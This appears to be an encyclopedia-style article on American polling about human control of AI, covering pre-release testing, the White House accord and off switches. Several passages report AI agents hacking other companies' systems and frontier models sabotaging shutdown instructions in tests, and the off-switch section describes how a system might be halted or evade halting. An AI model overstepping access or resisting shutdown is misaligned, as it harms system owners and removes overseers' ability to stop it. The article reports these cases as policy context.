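# Public demand for human control of AI and support for specific oversight measures

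## What people mean by human control, and how polls measure support

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the general aim that people should be able to direct, correct and stop AI systems. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important.

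To act on that goal, a legislature has to choose an oversight measure, meaning a specific rule or power such as mandatory testing, a licence or a shutdown order. It then has to decide which companies the measure covers, who enforces it and who bears the cost. People who agree on the goal may disagree on any of these choices, and how much they seem to disagree depends partly on how pollsters ask the question.

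The AP-NORC respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between goals, but they still rated some higher than others. About as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers as to human control, while only about half did so for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control highly. They differed more on speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

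Americans already strongly supported control of AI in 2018, but had little trust in the people who would exercise it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, well before chatbots were widely used, in which 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Only 26% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 41% for technology companies. The 2018 and 2026 questions are worded too differently to show a trend, but the 2026 majority is clearly not just a reaction to that year's events.

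### What the phrase covers

To some people, "human control" means being able to stop a system that acts against its operators' wishes. This became less hypothetical in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), such incidents fed fears that AI could pose a catastrophic threat. Two months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

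Control can also mean restraining the people who use AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing the harm. These threats call for different laws. A shutdown mechanism deals with a system that has stopped following instructions. A fraudster's system still follows them, so the remedy is more likely to be security rules, limits on access or criminal penalties. The 52% figure doesn't mean respondents were indifferent to runaway systems, since they had to pick one threat and most people in the same poll were also concerned about human survival.

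In a more everyday sense, human control means the right to deal with a person. Johns Hopkins University researchers surveyed 2,122 US adults in 2026, and more than 73% thought the law should entitle people to deal with a human being when they seek medical care, go to court, or turn to a school or a benefits office, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). The demand held across party lines. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a related survey of 5,154 adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not use AI at all.

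Which of these people mainly have in mind is hard to establish, because their answers depend on the question. Narrative Strategies, a consultancy, gave 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns about AI. Scams, misinformation and fake content came first with 59%, while 46% picked humans losing control of powerful AI systems, about the same share as for job losses and for unsafe use by children. In a separate question, 80% were concerned about AI making decisions about people without enough human judgment or a clear way to challenge mistakes. Picking from a list and answering a direct question are different tasks, so the gap between 46% and 80% does not prove that voters care more about the second problem. But it suggests that AP-NORC's eight in ten include many people who were thinking of AI's use in loan applications or hospitals, and some of them may have little interest in rules for the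 most advanced models.

### The main oversight measures

Rules for advanced AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which each law defines by its own criteria. The measures that come up most often in polls and bills are these:

- Pre-release testing means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it.
- An off switch is a technical and legal means of halting a running AI system.
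- Licensing is a rule that a company may not build or release certain models without a public body's approval.
- A pause or ban stops companies from building certain models, whether for a set time, until someone has shown them to be safe, or for good.
- Limits on computing power ("compute") restrict how much of it a developer may use to train or run a model. A compute threshold is a milder device: it sets the amount of training compute above which a law applies.

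These measures overlap in practice. A licensing body would need test results to make decisions, and a ban that lasts until researchers prove safety is close to a licence that nobody can yet obtain. Testing alone gives a government information but no power to act on it. Measures can also be voluntary. The day before Quinnipiac released its results, President Donald Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would accept third-party safety assessments and tighter internal controls without new federal rules, Claims Journal reported. A respondent who supports "safety testing" may be picturing something much stricter than this agreement, or something looser.

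### Four levels of support

It helps to separate four things that a poll might measure, each nearer to political action than the one before.

AP-NORC measured the most general kind of support, which is support for the aim of keeping AI under human control. Almost nobody has a reason to oppose that aim, and even a company that fights a testing law will usually say it has the same aim.

Other poll questions test support for a type of measure. Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. Because the question mentions a drawback, the result is more informative than a bare yes or no. The question doesn't specify who would write the standards, what would happen to a company that failed them or who objects.

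Support for a named bill, with its costs and opponents stated, is harder to win. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that advocates rules for advanced AI, polled people on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks or legal violations to the government. Respondents read that supporters think current law leaves such employees open to retaliation, and that opponents expect costly disputes and leaks of proprietary information. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, reports that 69% supported the bill, 14% opposed it and 17% were not sure. A real campaign is a harder test of support, because opponents can spend months repeating whichever objection works best.

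At the last level, the issue is a reason to vote for or against a candidate. Political scientists use the term salience for how much an issue matters to voters relative to others. Somebody may favour mandatory testing and still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. AI ranked low among the issues American voters named in 2026, and a legislator who votes against a popular measure of low salience runs little risk at the next election. Many voters who do care about AI may also not know which candidate to reward, since 39% of adults trust neither party on it.

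### Who answers a poll

The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac surveys use probability samples, in which each member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. NORC randomly selects households for a standing panel called AmeriSpeak. It then adjusts each survey for people who did not respond, giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. In a July 2026 poll on the same panel, NORC weighted by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). For the September survey, NORC interviewed people online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, and the margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

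Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers rather than using a panel, and they call back at least three times if nobody answers, as described in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. They reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, for a margin of error of 3.5 points. Random dialling still leaves other sources of error. Many people never answer unknown numbers, and weighting corrects for this only to the extent that those who answer resemble the rest of their demographic group.

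The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), by contrast, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in web panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. The panels came from a company called Cint. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to anyone who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, which covers chance variation and assumes that weighting has made the panel behave like a random sample. No formula covers the possibility that people who join survey panels see AI differently from people who do not. AIPI's likely voters are also a narrower group than all adults. Given these differences, a gap of a few points between this survey and the September polls means very little.

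AIPI also has a stake in the outcome, since its case for regulation is stronger if the public agrees. But it published every question in full, so anybody can judge the wording. It also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov, an established pollster, to repeat some of its questions, and that the results closely matched. That is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't test the wording, because YouGov used the same words. The survey still deserves close attention because it covers more oversight measures, in more formats, than either September poll.

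### How the question shapes the answer

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, advises that the answers to a closed question can be affected by which options it offers, how it describes them, how many there are and what order they appear in. Most polling on AI policy uses four formats.

An importance rating, like AP-NORC's, lets respondents rate every item on the list as important, so it shows what they value but is a poor guide to what they would sacrifice.

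AIPI asked three agree/disagree questions about control, each presenting a single statement. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each statement, and agreement was highest for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. AIPI also asked eight support-or-oppose questions that summarised the arguments of both sides, and support on these ranged from 55% to 71%. Some of that gap comes from content, since the eight questions covered matters such as export controls and international agreements that are contentious in their own right. Some of it probably comes from the format, but AIPI did not test any one proposal in both formats, so the size of that effect is unknown.

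A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated policies, so support for one depends heavily on the other. AIPI asked about banning new data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, from the respondent's community. The ban drew 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements. The wording of the ban was identical in both questions. Quoting either figure as "support for a local ban" omits the alternative that respondents were offered.

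Results also depend on how evenly the options are described. The AI Policy Institute says its forced-choice questions pair each option with its strongest objection, but the published wording only partly matches that description. In the question that produced its largest margin, 78% for mandatory guardrails against 8% for no regulation, the guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. Under the no-regulation option, users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity. That option mentions none of the benefits an opponent of regulation would cite, such as faster innovation or an edge over China. Guardrails would surely still lead if the options were described more fairly, though perhaps by less than 70 points.

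The most informative design is the conjoint experiment. Researchers show each respondent proposals with randomly varied features, such as the enforcing agency, the penalty or the cost to consumers, and use the respondents' choices to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. Conjoint experiments are rarer than ordinary polls because they are slower and more expensive.

Earlier questions in a poll can affect answers to later ones. AIPI's respondents answered six questions on government testing and review, two of which mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, before they reached the statements about control. Langer Research, a polling firm, lists such context effects, along with the framing and balance of questions, among the common ways a questionnaire distorts opinion. AIPI's order would tend to raise concern, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from the toplines.

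### A worked example of agreement bias

Some people say "agree" to almost any survey statement, out of politeness or haste or because they have no view. Researchers call this acquiescence bias, or agreement bias. It could affect one of the most quotable numbers on AI, which comes from an agree/disagree question in a survey by AIPI. In that survey, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 7% disagreed and 10% were not sure.

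Suppose that a share *a* of respondents, in per cent, agrees with whatever it reads, and that everyone else answers sincerely. The habitual agreers then supply *a* points of the 84. The remaining 84 − *a* points come from the sincere respondents, who make up 100 − *a* per cent of the sample, so the rate of agreement among them is

(84 − *a*) / (100 − *a*).

If *a* is 10, this gives 74/90, or about 82%. If *a* is 20, it gives 64/80, or 80%. The correction is small because most of the people it removes would probably agree anyway. Sincere respondents would be evenly split only if *a* were 68, meaning that about two-thirds of the sample was not reading the question.

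A harsher test is to assume that everyone who agrees out of habit is really an opponent. Support in the whole sample then falls to 74% in the first case and 64% in the second. Only a bias of 34 points would bring it down to half, so agreement bias alone cannot have created this majority.

The 10% value is close to the bias researchers have measured on a platform run by the company that supplied AIPI's respondents, and 20% allows a margin. Experiments can measure this bias by giving half of the respondents a statement and the other half its negation. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share accepting the statement would match the share rejecting its negation. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports such a test from August 2025, using true and false claims about American politics. The average gap was about 12 points on the company's platform, Lucid/Cint, and about 5 on a second, higher-quality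 panel. The paper attributes part of the problem on Lucid/Cint to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and reports that attention checks did not fully remove it. The comparison with AIPI's polls is loose, because the habit of agreeing may be stronger or weaker for statements about policy than for facts people half remember.

The calculation leaves out several other sources of error. The statement claims both that the risk is serious and that Congress should act, so a person who accepts only one of these claims cannot answer accurately. It mentions no counterarguments or drawbacks, and "addressed" could mean anything from a hearing to a ban. The six preceding questions may have primed concern, and the sample may be skewed in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The calculation also assumes that each person either answers sincerely or agrees automatically. In reality, most people drift towards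 agreement only on subjects they have not thought about, and for many voters the loss of control over AI is one of those. The 84% is good evidence that voters would like Congress to take the risk seriously, but weak evidence that they support any particular bill.

### General and specific opinion

The best-known research on the subject suggests that support can grow as a proposal becomes more concrete. In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril compared Americans' views of government in general with their views of particular programmes. About half of the public counted as conservative on broad questions about federal power and interference, but about two-thirds counted as liberal on specific questions, such as federal aid for schools or medical care for the elderly. Many people therefore wanted less government overall but also wanted it to do more in most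 specific areas.

In *Ideology in America* (2012), Christopher Ellis and James Stimson describe the same pattern in later decades of survey data. They separate symbolic ideology, the label people choose for themselves, from operational ideology, what people want government to do and spend. A substantial group of people call themselves conservative but favour more spending in many areas. Their general attitude draws on values and identity, while their opinion of a specific programme draws on whom it helps.

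The same could happen with AI, where people might distrust regulation in general but support nearly every rule that a pollster describes. The Rutgers survey, which used an online nonprobability sample, shows a slight version of this pattern. In that survey, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support was higher for particular rules, with 76% wanting employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants and 77% wanting schools to disclose when they use it to evaluate students. Part of the difference may again come from question format, since the general question set regulation against innovation and disclosure is a small burden.

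AIPI found the opposite pattern. While 84% wanted Congress to address the loss of control, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Before answering the second question, respondents read that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow the United States while China continued without restrictions. Among Republicans, support was 82% on the first question and 49% on the second.

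## Safety testing before release

Of the majority who favor human control of AI in general, more support pre-release testing than shared international standards. Pollsters ask about testing more often than any other measure, and in national surveys from 2024 to 2026, between 59% and 89% of Americans supported some version of it. The figures vary partly because pollsters describe different testing rules. The developer or outsiders may do the testing, the rule may cover the most powerful general-purpose models or the software a bank uses to approve loans, and failing the test may or may not stop a model's release. At the federal level, testing of frontier models was still voluntary in December 2026.

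### Eight wordings in one survey

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices between a stricter and a lighter approach, and three were support-or-oppose questions about a single proposal.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against | Not sure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
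| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill making companies test the most powerful systems before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, similar to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% |
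| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review process before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% |

Support was highest when the only alternative was no regulation. It fell to between 62% and 69% when AIPI offered a more appealing alternative, such as voluntary review or standards written by the companies. Support was 16 points lower in the least popular forced choice than in the most popular, and the share choosing the lighter option was 16 points higher, while 14% were not sure in both. Some voters who reject having no rules would apparently accept fairly weak ones.

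The choice between required and voluntary review is the best measure of support for mandatory testing, because the two options differ mainly in whether companies may decline. Under both, the federal government tests advanced models before release. AIPI gave no arguments for or against either option, and respondents preferred required review by almost three to one. But AIPI did not specify what would happen to a model that failed, so the result doesn't show how many of the 65% who chose required review would let the government block a release.

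The support-or-oppose questions differ in who does the testing. A bill requiring companies to run the tests themselves had 71% support, while national-security testing by government experts had 59%. Respondents read that the government testing could give the government too much influence over private companies. Voters may trust government testers less, but question order could also explain part of the gap. The national-security question was the first about AI in the survey, while the bill question came after twenty others that could have raised concern.

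Party loyalty may also play a part. Democrats were 5 to 12 points more supportive than Republicans in all five forced choices, but nine points less supportive of national-security testing. AIPI described that testing as something the federal government was already doing with companies. In June 2026 the federal government was run by the Trump administration, and 94% of the Democrats in AIPI's sample disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling his job. With about 350 respondents from each party, much of that nine-point gap could be due to chance. Still, people may well be warier of government testing when they distrust the current administration.

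AIPI concludes that support for oversight persists across question framings, and the oversight option did win by at least five to two on all eight questions. But this is a weaker test than it may appear, because the same people seem to have answered every question, and people tend to stay consistent with what they said a minute earlier. AIPI mentions split-sample experiments, in which different respondents see different wordings, but its published results list no separate samples for these questions. AIPI also presents some results generously. It claims in one chart's title that every oversight measure tested clears 65% among Republicans, but the chart leaves out required review, at 62%, and government-led standards, at 61%.

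### Voters under 35

Only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 chose required over voluntary review, 15 points below the sample as a whole. But 77% of this age group agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 74% wanted a guaranteed off switch. Young voters' support was therefore 27 points lower for required review than for congressional action, compared with a gap of 19 points among all voters. Part of each gap comes from the switch from an agree/disagree statement to a forced choice, but the format changed in the same way for every age group.

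The 50% figure for young voters is imprecise. AIPI's smaller groups contain roughly 200 to 400 people, and in a group of 200, chance alone could move the result by about seven points in either direction. Some young voters were not sure, so fewer than half preferred voluntary review. The age difference is probably real, because it fits other answers in AIPI's survey, where 41% of the youngest group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

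### Surveys with other designs

AIPI's respondents read only a sentence or two against each proposal, and some of its forced-choice questions included no arguments. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their verdict. Experts from both sides of the debate review the material to check that the briefing is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest ones in use.

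The latest wave of the Program for Public Consultation's survey, reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that the private sector can address risks faster than the government. Larger majorities, of 77% to 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing.

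Among respondents, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before they are put into use, compared with 81% in March 2024. 78% supported letting the government audit programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, compared with 77% in 2024. Republicans were at least as supportive as Democrats of both measures. In addition, 74% would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained these programs.

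This is good evidence that people support testing even when they know the objections. But the Maryland questions were about a different kind of AI, programs that make decisions that greatly affect people's lives in areas such as health care, banking, hiring and criminal justice. The test would look for illegal or biased decisions and for security weaknesses. Tests of frontier models look for other things, such as whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon, and a person could reasonably want one kind of test without the other.

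Among surveys on the most powerful systems, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports the highest support. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, and 89% supported independent, third-party review before deployment, while 11% opposed it. The same share supported making companies publish their safety-test results. Older people were again more supportive, with 63% of those aged 65 and over strongly supporting publication, compared with 47% of adults under 30.

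Verasight's results leave no room for people who were not sure, and this accounts for much of the difference from AIPI. On AIPI's question about a testing bill, 71% were in favour and 13% against. Among those who gave an opinion, supporters therefore made up

71 / (71 + 13) ≈ 85%.

If AIPI's undecided voters had split the way the others did, the gap between the two surveys would shrink from 18 points to about 4. On the choice between required and voluntary review, the same calculation puts support for required review at 65 / (65 + 22), or about 75%. Support is therefore still somewhat lower when review is compulsory, even with undecided voters excluded.

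Verasight recruits its panel partly through random samples of addresses and phone numbers, while the Maryland researchers, like AIPI, used opt-in panels. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which used random dialling, found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development, so opt-in panels alone don't explain the majority. Standards are broader than tests, though, and companies might have to meet them only after release.

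Republican voters' views matter particularly because their party held the White House and both chambers of Congress. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 71% thought the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems. Another 17% preferred companies to test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The 71% is nine points higher than the share of Republicans in AIPI's survey who chose required review. But ARI's question had no "not sure" option, and AIPI's figure rises to 72% when undecided respondents are excluded.

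ARI's poll is less neutral than that agreement might suggest. Before the question on required testing, respondents read that President Trump was considering federal tests of advanced AI and wanted some safeguards on AI agents. They also chose between a quotation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, about letting the private sector "cook", and one from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about making sure that things stay safe. ARI had an interest in the answers. Rocco mentions in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* that the group wrote to the White House that same week to recommend mandatory testing.

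The poll is more useful for comparing possible testers, because ARI asked the same people about two of them in the same format. Mandatory audits by independent third parties had 85% support, while testing by the federal government had 77%, even though ARI told respondents that Trump was considering government testing.

### Who should write the rules

People who want AI systems tested may still disagree about who should decide what counts as passing. Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but that they disagree on who should create them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to separate the purpose of regulation from who writes it.

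They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals: three pairs on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. A short text on the benefits and risks introduced each topic. The proposals varied at random in three features:

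- The objective was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- The authors of the regulation were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The regulation would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international to national regulation, but by only about 3 points each.

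A 12-point effect looks small beside AIPI's margins, partly because of how conjoint experiments count. It means that proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of their contests and those aimed at innovation about 44%. But in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so the objective could not affect the result, and each proposal won half the time on average. If *w* is the share of the remaining contests that the safety proposal won, then

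0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *w* = 0.56,

which makes *w* about 0.6. When respondents really had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about six times in ten. For government authorities against technology firms, the same calculation gives only about 53%.

This preference for government is much narrower than AIPI's 62% to 24% for government-led standards. One reason is that preferences differed between countries. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authorities, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Preferences also differed by topic, with respondents favouring government for rules on policing and warfare but having no clear preference for rules on the workplace. The preference for government was very weak in the first set of proposals respondents saw, and 3 to 4 points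 stronger in the second and third.

Respondents in five of the seven countries leaned towards international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The American result fits AIPI's finding that only 55% of US voters supported shared international standards.

The preference for safety was more consistent. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and fell short of statistical significance only in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, while left-right ideology made little difference. It was about 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most legislators and company executives belong to the first group, which may partly explain why policy differs from public opinion.

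About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably did not create the pattern. More importantly, Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about testing or any other specific measure. Respondents chose between purposes, which have no enforcement costs or delays attached. The experiment supports the claim that people put safety first when it competes with innovation, but it did not measure how much they would give up for a testing law.

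Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, is further from public preferences than the Chinese or European approaches. Their American results support this on innovation and self-regulation, but Americans had no clear preference on national flexibility.

### A testing bill without a vote

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make federal testing of advanced AI a legal requirement. The Energy Department would have to run a testing programme and assess how likely harmful incidents are, including people losing control of a system, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is closer to the government testing that 59% of voters polled by AIPI supported than to the company-run tests that 71% supported.

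The government already tested some models without such a law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI systems for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and by June 2026 it had agreements to test the most advanced models of several companies. CAISI exists only by executive action, so a later administration could close it. When AIPI asked voters about establishing it in law, 64% were in favour and 17% against, with almost no difference between the parties. Hawley makes a similar argument for his bill, saying he was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

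The informal arrangements were also hard for outsiders to check. Under an executive order Trump issued on 2 June 2026, officials drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it private. Voters who told pollsters that they supported government review therefore could not have known what the review involved. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics were warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. In September, a coalition urged Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

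By mid-September the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not reached a Senate floor vote, and no other AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. Neither party had united behind a plan. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, expected no vote on AI, citing other priorities in a short working period. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

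Opposition from Republican leaders made progress even harder. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. Johnson's argument about China is weaker against testing, which is a much milder measure than a moratorium. Democrats prepared their own testing bills in November.

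### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after Johnson's remarks, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

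The companies also agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that they promised to work on preventing their tools from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.

In October Trump announced a task force on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

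The accord had no dates until the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

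### Voluntary commitments and public preference

The accord includes checks by outsiders, which the polls show to be popular. But the respondents in those polls were mostly supporting required checks, and the accord is voluntary. Each company also hires its own auditor. Reuters describes the auditor's task as comparing a system with its designers' intentions, but a model could work as intended and still help somebody carry out a cyberattack. None of the reported terms makes a model's release depend on what the auditor finds.

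The policy is closer to voluntary review, which 22% of voters in AIPI's poll chose, than to required review, which 65% chose. Republicans also preferred required review, by 62% to 24%. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but 82% of Republican voters in ARI's poll agreed that Big Tech companies developing powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves. The wording was leading, and fewer would probably have agreed with a more neutral statement.

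Other surveys without that problem also show little trust in the industry. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% of adults thought the main purpose was to benefit the companies, and 9% thought it was to protect the public. If the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and the rest are not sure. Distrust of companies therefore does not always lead to confidence in government.

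The administration argues that voluntary commitments protect the public without holding back an industry that Trump has vowed not to "stifle". Trump described the accord as "a form of protection" and had earlier argued that the government already has criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Sacks, by then a Trump adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Voluntary action is also quick. The companies signed while Congress was still looking for a bill it could pass, and their first deadlines fall about three months after signing. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, which leaves room for binding rules if the commitments fail. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's "hoax" description, favoured a similar sequence in which industry works out the rules and Congress later turns some into law.

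The argument from speed is serious, and most of the Maryland respondents found a version of it convincing before they went on to support compulsory tests. Its weakness is that a voluntary promise is least reliable when a company would lose its lead over a rival by keeping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

All these polls ended before the accord was signed, so they can't show whether it has satisfied some of the people who wanted required review. Republicans are the most likely to have changed their minds. ARI's respondents backed mandatory testing after reading that Trump was considering government tests, but since September he has praised self-policing.

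## Off switches and emergency shutdown powers

An off switch is the usual proposal for dealing with a model that passes its tests but can still cause harm once people are using it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was similar across parties, at 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans. It was lower, at 76%, among people who had not voted for either main candidate in 2024.

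Some respondents will have agreed out of habit, but agreement bias is far too small to produce a majority this large. The more serious problem is that it is unclear what they were agreeing to. AIPI acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and its description of the question doesn't include who would use the switch, what would justify using it, or what would happen to people who relied on the system.

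"Guaranteed" is also a demanding requirement. AIPI notes that researchers considered reliable shutdown an unsolved problem before the current generation of models existed, and that frontier models have since sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests.

### Where a shutdown can act

There are three places to intervene, according to AIPI: the computing hardware, the deployed model, and the data center's power and network.

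Hardware controls are the least direct option because they act on chips rather than on the model itself. A government can require a licence for the specialised chips that frontier models need, or require chips to support hardware attestation, which verifies what a chip is and how it is being used. These controls can keep a developer from training a new model or running one for millions of users, but they are much less useful in an emergency. Chips sold without these features keep working, and cutting off a chip stops every model on it unless the chip can report which model it is running.

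Controls on the deployed model are faster and more precise. Most people use frontier models through the developer's own servers, so the developer can block an account, slow the model down, disable one of its abilities or stop it altogether. Stopping the model also halts most agents, even one that has broken into another company's computers, because an agent normally needs the model on the developer's servers for each new step. However, any malicious program the agent has already planted may keep running.

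This method fails if the developer loses control of its own servers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that changes its servers' passwords, locks out the people trying to stop it, and attacks the electricity grid. The author considers this science fiction. If it did happen, the remaining option would be to cut the data center's power or network connection, which works whatever the software is doing but also stops everything else in the building. A large AI service may also run in several data centers, and the operator would have to find and disconnect all of them.

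None of these methods can guarantee the shutdown of a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anybody who has them and enough chips can run the model. The developer can close its own service and a government can close a data center, but neither can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Hardware controls might limit who can run the largest models at scale, but only on chips that have them. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems would therefore rule out publishing their weights, which few of AIPI's respondents are likely to have had in mind.

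### Two events in the summer of 2026

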